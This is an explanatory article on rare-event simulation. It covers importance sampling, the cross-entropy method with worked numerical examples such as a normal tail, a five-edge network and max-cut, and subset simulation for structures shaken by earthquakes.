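# Rare-Event Simulation: How Directed Search Finds One-in-a-Billion Failures

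## Rare failures, plain sampling and importance sampling

Rare-event simulation is a group of computational methods for studying events that a model almost never produces, such as the collapse of a sound bridge in an earthquake or a near collision between two aircraft. The methods estimate the probability of such an event and produce examples of it. They steer a simulator towards the failure, then correct the probability estimate to account for the steering. They grew out of the Monte Carlo method, which dates from the 1940s and estimates a quantity by repeated random sampling. Structural engineers, insurers, designers of communication networks and people who test self-driving cars all use rare-event simulation.

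A simulator takes a set of inputs and returns a run. In the earthquake example in *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015), the inputs are the ground's movements at each instant, and the run is the building's resulting motion. The base distribution is the probability distribution of the inputs in normal operation. Each run gets a score, a single number that measures how close it came to failure. Engineers call this score a performance function or limit state function. For collision avoidance, it is usually the miss distance, the closest approach between two vehicles (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). Failure is the event that the score passes a threshold, and p is its probability under the base distribution.

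The failure probability p depends on the base distribution, so if the engineers have modelled the ground motion badly, even a perfect estimate of p will differ from the true one.

### Plain Monte Carlo and its cost

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw N independent runs from the base distribution and count the failures. This is plain Monte Carlo. Write 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that does not. The average of these N numbers is the estimate, and its expected value is p. Since 1 and 0 are their own squares, each number has mean square p and therefore variance p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent numbers divides the variance by N. The relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability, is then

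√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

When p is small, the relative error is very nearly 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, whatever the system. If p is 10⁻⁹, that takes about 10¹¹ runs, and Owen (2018) gives the same figure in *Monte Carlo*. At one second per run, this is some 3,200 years of computing, but Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, describe industrial codes in which a single evaluation can occupy a processor for several days.

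With far fewer than 1/p runs, the estimate is usually zero. A million runs will show no failure 99.9% of the time if p = 10⁻⁹, and about 37% of the time if p = 10⁻⁶. A million runs without a failure are therefore only weak evidence that a system has the lower failure probability rather than one a thousand times higher. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, with N runs, plain Monte Carlo converges on the right answer as p shrinks if and only if Np grows without bound.

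Beck and Zuev point out that the accuracy of plain sampling doesn't depend on the number of random inputs or the shape of the failure region, so the formula above holds even if the region is jagged or scattered. The methods that improve on plain sampling give up some of this robustness.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the runs from a different distribution, the proposal distribution, in which failures are common, and reweights them to recover the original probability. Let f(x) be the density of the base distribution at input x and g(x) the density of the proposal. The probability of failure is the integral of f over the inputs that fail. Multiply and divide by g:

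p = ∫ f(x) dx = ∫ (f(x)/g(x)) g(x) dx, both integrals running over the failing inputs.

The right-hand side is an average under g, so we can estimate it by sampling. We draw N inputs from g, give each failing input the importance weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x), give the others zero, and take the mean. A failing input that is a thousand times more likely under the proposal g than under the base distribution f gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is unbiased as long as g puts some density on every failing input that f can produce.

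Unbiased does not mean accurate. The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × (∫ f(x)²/g(x) dx − p²), again over the failing inputs,

and this can be far smaller than the plain Monte Carlo variance, far larger, or infinite. The damage comes from places where g is small and f is not: such a place rarely turns up in the sample, and when it does it arrives with an enormous weight.

The formula also shows that the best proposal is the base distribution restricted to failing inputs and rescaled to sum to one. Its density is f(x)/p on the failing inputs and zero elsewhere. Every draw from it fails and has weight f(x) divided by f(x)/p, which is p, so the variance is zero and a single draw gives the exact answer. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) proves this result. However, the density depends on p, which is unknown. Drawing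 from it also requires knowing which inputs fail, and the simulation is run mostly to find that out.

The ideal proposal is still useful as a target. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the proposal. For a rare event, this divergence is the average, over draws from the ideal proposal, of the logarithm of the ratio of the ideal density to the actual one. Plain Monte Carlo draws from the base distribution, so the ratio is 1/p at every failing input, the divergence is log(1/p), and the theorem gives the familiar requirement of roughly 1/p draws. Beh and colleagues have since sharpened the result into an exact condition. In words, the estimate converges to p when no single typical failure contributes a noticeable share of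 the total.

### Effective sample size

Practitioners use the effective sample size to watch for that trouble. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. The standard formula divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. It gives n for n equal weights and about 1 if one weight dwarfs the rest.

Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks, some of which cannot start until others finish, takes more than 70 days. Each task takes a random time with an exponential distribution, and the project lasts about 18 days on average. Since 70 is roughly four times 18, a natural proposal makes every task four times as long on average. Owen tried this with 10,000 runs and got an effective sample size of 4.9, with one run holding 43% of the weight. A better proposal stretched only the four tasks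 on the critical path, the chain in which any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, it gave a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, a standard error near 1% of that, and an effective sample size of 7,470. The variance was about 1,200 times smaller than plain sampling would have given. Both proposals made long projects common, but the first also stretched six tasks that had little to do with the overrun, and this made the weights more uneven. The problem is worse with thousands of random inputs, where nearly all the weight can fall on a few draws.

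The diagnostic's formula treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the quantity being averaged. Owen questions this assumption, and *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) re-examines the approximations behind the formula. The diagnostic also cannot account for regions the sample did not reach. A proposal that misses half of the failures can still produce very even weights on the other half.

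### A failure six standard deviations out

A single random input is enough to illustrate all of this, without a simulator. Let X be a standard normal variable. The score is X itself, and a failure occurs when X exceeds 6. The exact failure probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so plain Monte Carlo needs about 10¹¹ draws for 10% error.

Take as the proposal a normal distribution with the same spread and mean 6. The weight is the ratio of two normal densities, exp(−x²/2) over exp(−(x − 6)²/2), which simplifies to

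w(x) = exp(18 − 6x).

Half of the draws now exceed 6. A draw exactly at 6 has weight e⁻¹⁸, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and one at 7 has weight 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹. The average weight among the failing draws is 2p, because they make up half the sample and the overall mean is p when the other draws count as zero.

To find the error, we need the mean square of the terms. Under the proposal, this is the integral of w(x)² g(x) above 6, which equals the integral of w(x) f(x) above 6 because w times g is f. Completing the square in the exponent turns that integral into e³⁶ × P(X > 12), or 4.3 × 10¹⁵ × 1.8 × 10⁻³³, which is 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. Dividing by p² gives 7.9, and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance per draw of about 6.9. Averaging N draws divides this variance by N, and a 10% error means a relative variance of 0.01, so N is about 690. Plain sampling needs roughly 150 million times as many draws.

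About 345 of those 690 draws fail, and their effective sample size is about 88 because the draws just above 6 have most of the weight. The effective sample size computed from all 690 weights would be only one or two, because the proposal is a very poor substitute for the normal distribution as a whole, though it only needs to be a good one above 6.

How much depends on putting the mean in the right place? The same calculation works for any mean, and for other shapes of proposal.

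| Proposal | Share of draws that fail | Relative variance per draw | Draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| Normal, mean 3 | 0.13% | 940 | 94,000 |
| Normal, mean 6 | 50% | 6.9 | 690 |
| Normal, mean 9 | 99.9% | 570 | 57,000 |
| 6 plus an exponential variable with mean 1/6 | 100% | 0.003 | 1 |

Going halfway to the failure removes six of the eleven orders of magnitude. The exponential proposal, which Owen sets as an exercise, is so close to the ideal that a single draw has an error of about 5%. A normal variable that exceeds 6 usually does so by very little, and the exponential matches how quickly the remaining probability falls.

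Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, study both kinds of proposal in problems with thousands of random inputs. They show that after the mean is moved to the most likely failure, the relative error still grows slowly as the event gets rarer. In the normal example, the relative variance rises roughly in proportion to the threshold. At a threshold of 12, where p is 1.8 × 10⁻³³, the shifted normal needs about 1,400 draws, up from 690. One of their remedies uses an exponential shape in the direction leading into the failure region and corrects for the curvature of the region's boundary. They prove that this method's relative error shrinks as the event gets rarer.

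Importance sampling also helps with distributions other than the normal. In *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, Biondini (2015) calculates that the chance of at least 85 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. Plain sampling would need over 10¹⁴ repetitions of the hundred tosses to estimate this with 10% error. Importance sampling needs only a few hundred if it simulates a coin that lands heads 85% of the time and weights the results to correct for the bias. The best bias is 85% because the most likely way to get at least 85 heads is to get exactly 85.

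Choosing a mean of 6 required knowing where the failure was, and the 690 draws do not include the work of finding it. For a coin or a normal variable, there is nothing to find because the failure is specified in the problem itself. For a simulated aircraft, finding it may be the whole difficulty. Li and colleagues find the most likely failure beforehand by numerical optimisation, which in their setting needs derivatives of the score, and their guarantees assume that a single such point dominates all others. They note that this assumption is hard to verify with many inputs, and that if it is false, the shifted proposal can do worse than plain Monte Carlo. Adaptive methods start with no information about where the failure is and must find it from their own runs, either by adjusting the proposal in rounds or by passing through a series of intermediate levels, which are thresholds easier to reach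 than failure itself.

### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in testing a system by simulation. Falsification is finding any input that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis is finding the failing input with the highest density under the base distribution. Failure probability estimation is computing p. In the normal example, finding either 6.5 or 40 would be enough for falsification, the most likely failure is at the threshold, and p is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

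Falsification and estimation have very different requirements. Nearly every draw from the proposal with mean 9 is a failure, so it is better for falsification than the proposal with mean 6. But it needs about eighty times as many draws for estimation, because few of those draws land just above 6, where most of the failure probability lies. Someone who only wants to find a failure can ignore the weights and doesn't need a proposal whose density can be written down. Any optimiser that pushes the score over the threshold will do.

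Estimation has to cover the whole failure region, whereas falsification needs only one failure. Suppose that failure means X above 6 or below −6, which doubles p. The proposal with mean 6 still gives an unbiased estimate in theory, but a draw below −6 is more than twelve standard deviations from its mean and will almost never occur. With 690 draws, the estimate comes out at about half the true value, with a reported error of about 10%, and nothing in the sample indicates a problem. The same sampler still works for falsification because it easily finds failures above 6.

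The standard view is that an efficient proposal has to account for every important failure region. *Overconservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* argues that this is not strictly necessary, because missing the less significant regions need not do harm in typical experiments, and the usual analysis, which is based on relative error, can be too pessimistic. That seems right for a region holding a thousandth of the failures, but it does not apply to the two-sided example, where the missing region holds half of them.

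Searches built for falsification tend to converge on one failure, either the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) gives this as a reason to estimate the whole distribution of failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) makes the stronger argument that estimating p well also uncovers failures, and the most likely of these can then be picked out, so one task accomplishes all three. That is a good argument for a certifying authority to estimate p. But finding one failure may not take as many runs as estimating p, so the number of runs needed for one task is a poor guide to the number needed for the other.

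### Whether a limited search can reach the tail

When the goal is only a high score, the simplest method is to draw n candidates independently and keep the best. The best one lies in the top fraction t of the distribution with probability 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ, which is close to nt while nt is small. So the best of n is usually near the top 1/n and rarely far beyond it. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of a thousand candidates is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.8 and the best of a billion about 6.0.

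This arithmetic matters for proxies, the measurable scores that an optimiser maximises in place of what its users want. A proxy may agree well with the users' goal among ordinary candidates but diverge from it in the proxy tail, the region of extreme scores that random candidates almost never reach. By the best-of-n rule, an optimiser with a thousand tries has one chance in a million of hitting a one-in-a-billion candidate. On this reasoning, a limited optimiser is safe from the proxy tail because it has too few tries to be likely to reach it.

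The rule holds for independent draws from the base distribution, but not for importance sampling, which draws from a different one. In Beh and colleagues' comparison, plain Monte Carlo needs n times p to be large, while an importance sampler needs, at a minimum, n times q to be large, where q is the share of its own draws that fail. With the mean at 6, q is one half, so a one-in-a-billion event takes two draws on average. But that sampler was given the location of the failure region, and an optimiser that has to find the region must use some of its n candidates to do so.

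A directed search, which uses the scores of earlier runs to choose later ones, can escape the 1/n bound on some problems but not on all. If the score is flat everywhere outside the failure region, earlier runs give no information about where to look, and the search does no better than guessing. If the score rises steadily towards failure, as it does for the normal variable, a search that has found the right direction passes 6 in thirteen steps of one half. Real simulators lie somewhere between these extremes. For them, we need to find out how many runs a search needs, including those used for learning, to reach a region of probability p whose location it was not given, and how far that number falls below 1/p.

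## The cross-entropy method on a random network

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution, and for most simulators nobody knows a good one in advance. The cross-entropy method learns one from its own runs. It grew out of *Optimization of computer simulation models with rare events* (1997), in which the Israeli simulation researcher Reuven Rubinstein looked for ways to tune systems such as an inventory policy when backlogs had to be extremely rare. His algorithm kept the proposal in the same family as the base distribution (for example, exponential distributions with other means) and picked the member whose estimate had the smallest variance in a trial sample.

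Picking that member takes numerical optimisation, which can end at a local optimum, as Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein (2002) point out in *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities Using Cross-Entropy*. In 1999 Rubinstein minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which this literature also calls cross-entropy, instead of the variance. For many families the optimisation then reduces to computing a weighted average.

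### Fitting the proposal

Nobody can draw from the ideal proposal without already knowing the failures, so the cross-entropy method settles for the closest member of a convenient family. Write f for the base density, g* for the ideal proposal and g_v for the family member with parameter v. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between g* and g_v is

D = ∫ g*(x) ln[g*(x)/g_v(x)] dx.

D is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it becomes large when g_v puts little probability where failures are common. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem implies that the estimate needs few samples when D is small.

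To minimise D, split the logarithm of the ratio into a difference. The part with ln g*(x) does not involve v, so minimising D means maximising ∫ g*(x) ln g_v(x) dx. On the failing inputs g* equals f/p, and the unknown p only rescales the integral. It drops out of the maximisation, leaving

maximise ∫ f(x) ln g_v(x) dx over the failing inputs.

Importance sampling can estimate this integral. The method draws x₁, …, x_N from the current proposal and chooses v to maximise the sum of wᵢ ln g_v(xᵢ) over the draws that failed, where wᵢ is the importance weight of xᵢ.

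For a normal distribution with mean v and variance 1, ln g_v(x) is −(x − v)²/2 plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to v is x − v. Setting the weighted sum of these derivatives to zero gives

v = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, both sums over the failing draws.

The new mean is the weighted average of the failures. For an exponential distribution with mean v, the derivative of the log-density with respect to v is x/v² − 1/v, which leads to the same formula. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) notes that the formula holds for every natural exponential family parameterized by its mean, including the Poisson distribution.

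Minimizing divergence instead of variance makes little difference in the example of a standard normal variable that fails above 6. The cross-entropy criterion selects a mean of 6.16, the average value among failures, while the mean with the smallest variance is 6.08. Both need about 690 draws for 10% error. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein argue that the two criteria tend to agree more closely as the event becomes rarer.

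### Raising the threshold in rounds

The formula is useless if the sample contains no failures, because both sums are then empty. The method therefore begins with an easier event and works up to the real one:

1. Take the base distribution as the starting proposal.
2. Draw N inputs from the current proposal, run the simulator on each and sort the scores. Set the threshold at the score that the best fraction ρ of the runs reach. If this lies beyond the failure threshold, use the failure threshold instead.
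3. Refit the proposal to the runs at or above the threshold, using the weighted average. The weights always compare the current proposal with the original base distribution.
4. If the threshold is still short of failure, return to step 2 with the new proposal.
5. Otherwise draw N₁ fresh inputs from the last proposal and estimate p by importance sampling.

The user chooses N, N₁ and ρ, which usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) suggests about 1,000 draws a round, since a rough fit is good enough for a proposal, and about 100,000 for the final estimate.

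In the normal example, the variance is held at 1, so the method learns only the mean. With ρ = 0.1, the top tenth of a standard normal variable begins at 1.28 and averages 1.76. The second round draws around 1.76, so its top tenth begins at 1.76 + 1.28, or 3.04. The weights start to matter in this round. A draw at 4 counts for less than a fifth of a draw at 3.04, because it is much less likely under the base distribution. Weighting lowers the average of the top tenth from 3.51 to 3.32.

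| Round | Mean of the proposal | Threshold | Fitted mean | Expected failures in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 6 | 6.16 | 115 |
| Final estimate | 6.16 | 6 | | 563 |

These values are for exact averages. With 1,000 draws per round they vary slightly between attempts, and because the fourth threshold would exceed 6 by only 0.08, an attempt sometimes needs a fifth round. Normally, four rounds and a final sample of 1,000 take 5,000 evaluations in total and give an estimate of p with a relative error of about 8%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.5 × 10¹¹ draws to achieve the same error. A sampler with the mean already at 6 needed 690 draws for 10% error, so most of the 5,000 evaluations are used to find the failure region.

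Someone who only wants a failing input can stop sooner, because the third round has about a 97% chance of producing at least one. So 3,000 evaluations are usually enough to find a one-in-a-billion event. The same number of independent draws would have a three-in-a-million chance of finding one.

Under the base distribution, the chance of passing the threshold falls by a factor of 10 in the first round, about 80 in the second, 560 in the third and 2,000 in the fourth. These factors grow because refitting moves the whole bell curve, including the part beyond any draw so far. Doubling the failure threshold to 12 lowers p from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³³ but raises the number of rounds only from four to nine.

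### Five random edges

The direction to search is obvious in the normal example but less so in a network. De Boer and colleagues connect two points, A and B, by a network of five edges. The edge lengths are independent and exponentially distributed, with means 0.25, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the length of the shortest path from A to B, and a failure occurs when it is at least 2.

Each round used 1,000 draws and ρ = 0.1. The thresholds over the five rounds were 0.575, 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and 2. The fitted means after the last round were 1.692, 1.901, 0.129, 0.712 and 0.564. A final sample of 100,000 draws gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ for p, with an estimated relative error of 3%.

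Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million draws to reach the same 3% relative error, and its estimate was 1.30 × 10⁻⁵. The run took about 6,350 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for the final cross-entropy sample on the same computer. A plain Monte Carlo run with 10 million draws gave 1.65 × 10⁻⁵. The tutorial reports a relative error of 0.165 for that estimate. This looks like a mistake, because the estimate corresponds to 165 failures, for which the usual formula gives about 0.08.

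The method's fitted mean for the first edge was almost seven times the original, and for the second nearly five times, but the third edge's mean rose by less than a third, presumably because a longer third edge does little to lengthen the shortest path. In the project example, Owen chose by hand to stretch only the tasks on the critical path. Here the choice of which edges to stretch came from the weighted averages, without any information about the layout of the network.

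Learning used only 5,000 of the 105,000 runs. About 9,000 final draws would have been enough for a 10% error, making a total of about 14,000 runs, compared with 7.5 million for plain sampling. The fitted proposal is still a poorer match to its ideal than the one in the normal example, with a relative variance per draw of about 90 instead of 7. One likely reason is that several different combinations of long edges can make the shortest path long, and a proposal with independent edges can't match all of them closely.

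Kroese and colleagues report a similar calculation for a project with ten activities, each lasting one unit of time on average. The probability that the project takes at least 20 units is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. They also needed five rounds, but with 100,000 draws in each. A final million draws gave a relative error of 2%, compared with 60% for a million plain draws.

Reaching a rare event can be much easier than measuring its probability. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein simulated ten jobs passing through five stations, with 50 random service times, and estimated the chance of finishing very late. The cross-entropy method, with samples of 2,000, gave an estimate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, while plain sampling with the same computing time produced no such late finishes. But that estimate is an average over 100 repetitions, and the width of its confidence interval implies that a single repetition had a relative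 error well above 100%.

### Dropping the weights

Two small changes turn the estimator into a general optimiser. Step 3 omits the importance weights, and the algorithm runs until the threshold stops rising instead of stopping at a fixed failure threshold. Estimating p requires the weights because they correct each fit for the difference between the sampling distribution and the base distribution. Optimisation doesn't need this correction because its starting distribution is arbitrary.

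In the normal example with fixed variance, the unweighted mean rises by about 1.76 each round, to 1.76, 3.51, 5.26 and 7.02, and keeps rising without limit, while the weighted mean stops at 6.16. The weights direct the search toward the kind of high scores that a vast random sample would contain, whereas the unweighted search moves toward any higher score, however improbable the input was under the original distribution.

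De Boer and colleagues tested the optimiser on the max-cut problem, where the goal is to divide a network's nodes into two groups so that the total weight of the edges between the groups is as large as possible. They built a network of 400 nodes with a known best division. The proposal gave each node a probability of joining the first node's group, initially one half, and the optimiser drew 1,000 divisions in each round. The probabilities hardly moved towards the answer for three rounds, but then they began to approach it, and the optimiser found the best division in round 19, after 19,000 evaluations. A random division has a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰ of being the best one.

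A search like this works because partly correct divisions also earn a higher score. A division with a few more nodes on the correct side tends to score slightly higher, so the best tenth of each round contains slightly more correct placements than the rest. The effect is unusually clear here because the network was built around a planted solution, with every edge between the two correct groups heavier than the edges within them.

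Their results on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities, are more modest. On a standard problem with 53 cities, the method drew 28,090 tours a round for 31 rounds and ended with a tour 1.5% longer than the best known. Over 13 such problems, the average excess ranged from zero to 2.9%. The search found extremely rare short tours, but not always the shortest.

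Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein prove a result that connects rare-event estimation with optimisation. They assume that the inputs are independent, that each takes finitely many values and that only one combination attains the maximum score. If the failure threshold is set at that maximum, the best proposal puts all its probability on that combination, whatever the base distribution. This holds for both the variance and the divergence criterion. Maximising a score is therefore the limiting case of estimating its tail, and a search built for one task can largely be reused for the other. *CEopt* (2024) describes a MATLAB package of the same name that applies the method to general non-convex optimisation, and traces the method back to rare-event estimation.

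The optimiser can also stop too early. A search for a maximum normally refits the spread as well as the mean, so that the draws close in on the answer. In the normal example, the best tenth of each round has a standard deviation 0.41 times that of the whole round. Without weights, each step is therefore 0.41 times the previous one, and the mean converges to 1.76/(1 − 0.41), or about 3. The score keeps rising beyond 3, but the draws are by then too bunched together for the search to reach 6.

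### What ρ and the family can spoil

For yes-or-no inputs, the same collapse can happen within a round or two. De Boer and colleagues used the method to recover a hidden string of ten bits, with 50 guesses a round and ρ = 0.1. After one round, four of the ten probabilities had already reached 0 or 1, based on five guesses. All four were right, but the search could not have corrected a wrong one, because a bit whose probability is 0 or 1 never changes again. Their remedy is smoothing, which sets each new parameter to a weighted average of the fitted value and the previous one, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.9 on the fitted value.

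The choice of ρ can also halt the estimator. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein analyse a score equal to the smallest of n independent exponential variables. Suppose each has mean 1. If a run's score passes a threshold γ, every variable in that run exceeds γ. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, each variable averages γ + 1 across these runs, and this becomes the new fitted mean. The smallest of n exponential variables with mean v is exponential with mean v/n, so the top tenth of its values begins at 2.3v/n. With five variables, the next threshold is therefore 0.46(γ + 1).

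The thresholds rise from 0.46 to 0.67 and 0.77, then level off at 0.85. The probability that all five variables exceed 0.85 is 1.4%, so with ρ = 0.1 the method cannot reach events much rarer than that, however many rounds it runs. With ρ = 0.01 the thresholds level off at 11.7, where the probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁶. But a smaller ρ leaves fewer runs to fit, so each round needs a larger sample. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein's algorithm lowers ρ automatically when the thresholds stop rising, and enlarges the sample if this does not help.

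The choice of family is also part of the problem here. An exponential density is highest at zero, so even after its mean has grown, one of the five variables often comes out small and lowers the score. *Improved cross-entropy method for estimation* (Chan and Kroese, 2012) distinguishes two ways the basic method fails. The family may contain nothing close to the ideal proposal, or it may contain a good member that the method misses because its weighted rounds are noisy.

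Their remedy for the noisy fit is to draw samples from the ideal proposal, using a random walk confined to the failure region. An unweighted average of these samples then fits the parameters in one step. They tested it on coins that land heads 10% of the time, with failure defined as at least 60% heads. With 50 coins, p is 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the basic method's variance was about 20% higher than theirs. With 80 coins, the basic method's variance was more than 100 times higher. However, someone must first find a failing input from which to start the walk.

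Engineers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed a different method that is also called improved cross-entropy. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) describes it. With ρ = 0.1, the basic method fits on a tenth of its runs and discards the rest. The improved method uses every run in every fit and gives each one partial credit, Φ(−s/σ), where s is the distance by which the run's score falls short of failure and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A run exactly on the boundary gets one half. The width σ starts large and shrinks from round to round, until the credit is close to a plain pass or fail. The algorithm sets each new σ to keep the unevenness of the weights near a target value.

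When a family of distributions is too simple, the usual remedy is a mixture, a weighted combination of several distributions that can cover separate groups of failures. Brereton, Chan and Kroese proposed a mixture in *Fitting mixture importance sampling distributions via improved cross-entropy* (2011) because simple shifted families sometimes perform very badly. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub use mixtures for networks in *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (2023). These mixtures can represent the dependence between components, which a proposal with independent edges ignores.

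A more flexible distribution also has more parameters to fit from the same runs. In the comparisons in *Cross entropy-based importance sampling using Gaussian densities revisited* (Geyer, Papaioannou and Straub, 2019), a single normal distribution did better than a mixture. Chan and colleagues counter overfitting with a prior distribution on the parameters. Gao and Karniadakis start with about 20 components and let the algorithm remove the unnecessary ones. They also mix in a heavy-tailed distribution to sample far out in the early rounds, and reduce its share as the search proceeds.

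Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, report evaluation counts for a test problem with two inputs, four separate failure regions and a failure probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. TUM's improved method needed 11,000 evaluations for an error of about 5%, while plain sampling would need some 360 million. Gao and Karniadakis then trained a neural network to predict the score and ran the real simulator only at points chosen to be near the predicted failure boundary and spread apart. This cut the count to about 190 evaluations, or 220 with the initial training counted in full, at almost the same error. When they chose the points at random instead, the estimate was more than a third too low. In all these runs they gave the proposal four components to match the four failure regions, but nobody would know that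 number in advance for a new system.

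## Subset simulation of a structure under random shaking

The cross-entropy method fits its proposal to the best runs of each round, which works badly when the inputs far outnumber those runs. Thirty seconds of ground motion, with one value every fiftieth of a second, has 1,501 random inputs. Fitting a mean to each of them from 100 runs leaves an error of about 0.1 standard deviations per input. The weights multiply across inputs, so if the inputs are normal, these small errors together raise the mean square of the weights by a factor of about e¹⁵, or three million.

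*Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (Au and Beck, 2001) introduced subset simulation for engineering systems with many uncertain inputs. The method needs no fitted proposal and no weights. In the paper's structural problems, p is the probability that the response to random shaking exceeds a limit at any time during the record.

In the setup Beck and Zuev describe, engineers often start from white noise, a sequence of independent, normally distributed random numbers. They pass it through a digital filter that gives it the right mix of frequencies, then multiply the result by an envelope so that the shaking builds up and dies away. A model of the structure calculates the resulting motion one time step after another, and the score is the largest response over the whole record. If a building has several limits, such as a maximum sideways movement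 for each storey, the engineer divides each response by its limit and uses the largest ratio as the score, so the building fails when the score exceeds 1. Uncertain properties of the structure, such as its stiffness, can also be treated as random inputs.

Engineers call this the first-passage problem. It has no exact solution even for a linear oscillator, which is a single mass on a damped spring. At any instant, the oscillator's displacement is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, so it is normally distributed if the inputs are. Finding the probability that it exceeds six standard deviations at a chosen instant is therefore the same problem as the familiar example of a normal variable that fails above 6, but with 1,501 inputs instead of one.

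The probability of failure at any time during the shaking is harder to estimate. An oscillator with a period of one second reaches about 60 peaks in 30 seconds, counting both directions, and once the motion has settled, each peak exceeds b standard deviations with a probability of about exp(−b²/2). For a limit of 7 standard deviations, the total probability of failure is at most about 60 × 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. The failure region has many pieces because the displacement might pass the limit at many different moments. A proposal centred on the shaking that causes an early failure will hardly ever produce a late one.

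Au and Beck tried their method on an oscillator of this kind, driven by white noise, and on a five-storey building in an earthquake. The building model was nonlinear and hysteretic, meaning that a storey's resistance depends on how it has already moved, as it does once steel has yielded. The oscillator, but not the building, can also be handled with much less computation by an importance sampler that Beck and Zuev describe for linear systems with normal inputs. It builds its proposal from the separate failure events at each instant. Its relative error after N runs is close to 1/√N however small p is, so 100 runs give an error of about 10%. But it relies on linearity to locate every piece of the failure region in advance, which is impossible for the yielding building.

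### From splitting to subsets

The idea behind subset simulation was already fifty years old. *Subset sampling method*, a documentation page for OpenTURNS, an open-source library for uncertainty calculations, traces it to a 1951 paper on particles passing through matter. Kahn and Harris, who wrote the paper, called their technique splitting.

Suppose that a radiation shield lets through one neutron in a billion, and that it is divided into nine layers, each of which stops nine out of ten of the neutrons that enter it. Whenever a simulated neutron reaches a new layer, the program replaces it with ten copies, each carrying a tenth of its weight, and follows every copy through its own random collisions. About as many copies then cross the last layer as neutrons cross the first. Each copy that emerges has been through eight splits, so it counts as 10⁻⁸ of a neutron, and a few thousand starting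 neutrons produce hundreds of emerging copies.

Splitting works for neutrons because a neutron's future is still random when the program copies it, and the same is true of a building during an earthquake. *Reliability estimation for dynamical systems subject to stochastic excitation using subset simulation* describes a variant that copies a run when it first reaches an intermediate level and gives each copy new random shaking from then on. Copying fails when all the randomness is set at the start, as with the strengths of a bridge's members, because the copies would be identical. Au and Beck's method also covers such cases, because it makes small changes to the complete list of inputs.

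### Levels and survivors

Let F₁ be the event that the score passes the first intermediate level, F₂ the event that it passes the second, higher level, and so on up to F_L, which is failure itself. A run that passes a higher level has also passed all the lower ones, so

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_L given F_(L−1)).

If each factor is about a tenth, a modest sample can estimate it. The difficulty is in drawing runs that satisfy the condition. Drawing from the base distribution and discarding everything below the current level would bring back the cost of plain Monte Carlo. Ullmann and Papaioannou (2014), in *Multilevel Estimation of Rare Events*, explain the alternative with a simple expectation: where there is one failing input, there are probably others nearby. With 1,000 runs per level, the method works like this:

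1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the base distribution, run the simulator on each and sort the scores.
2. Place the level halfway between the 100th and 101st best scores, so that exactly a tenth of the runs pass it.
3. Starting from each of the 100 survivors, generate nine more inputs by a random walk that never drops below the level. Together with the survivors, this gives 1,000 runs above the level.
4. Sort these and repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the runs fail.
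5. Multiply 0.1 for each completed level by the share of failures in the last group.

The user doesn't need to know good levels beforehand because the scores determine them. Every run above a level is a draw from the base distribution restricted to scores above that level, so the method needs no weights. The last group of runs comes close to the ideal proposal, the base distribution restricted to failures, without requiring the user to write down its density.

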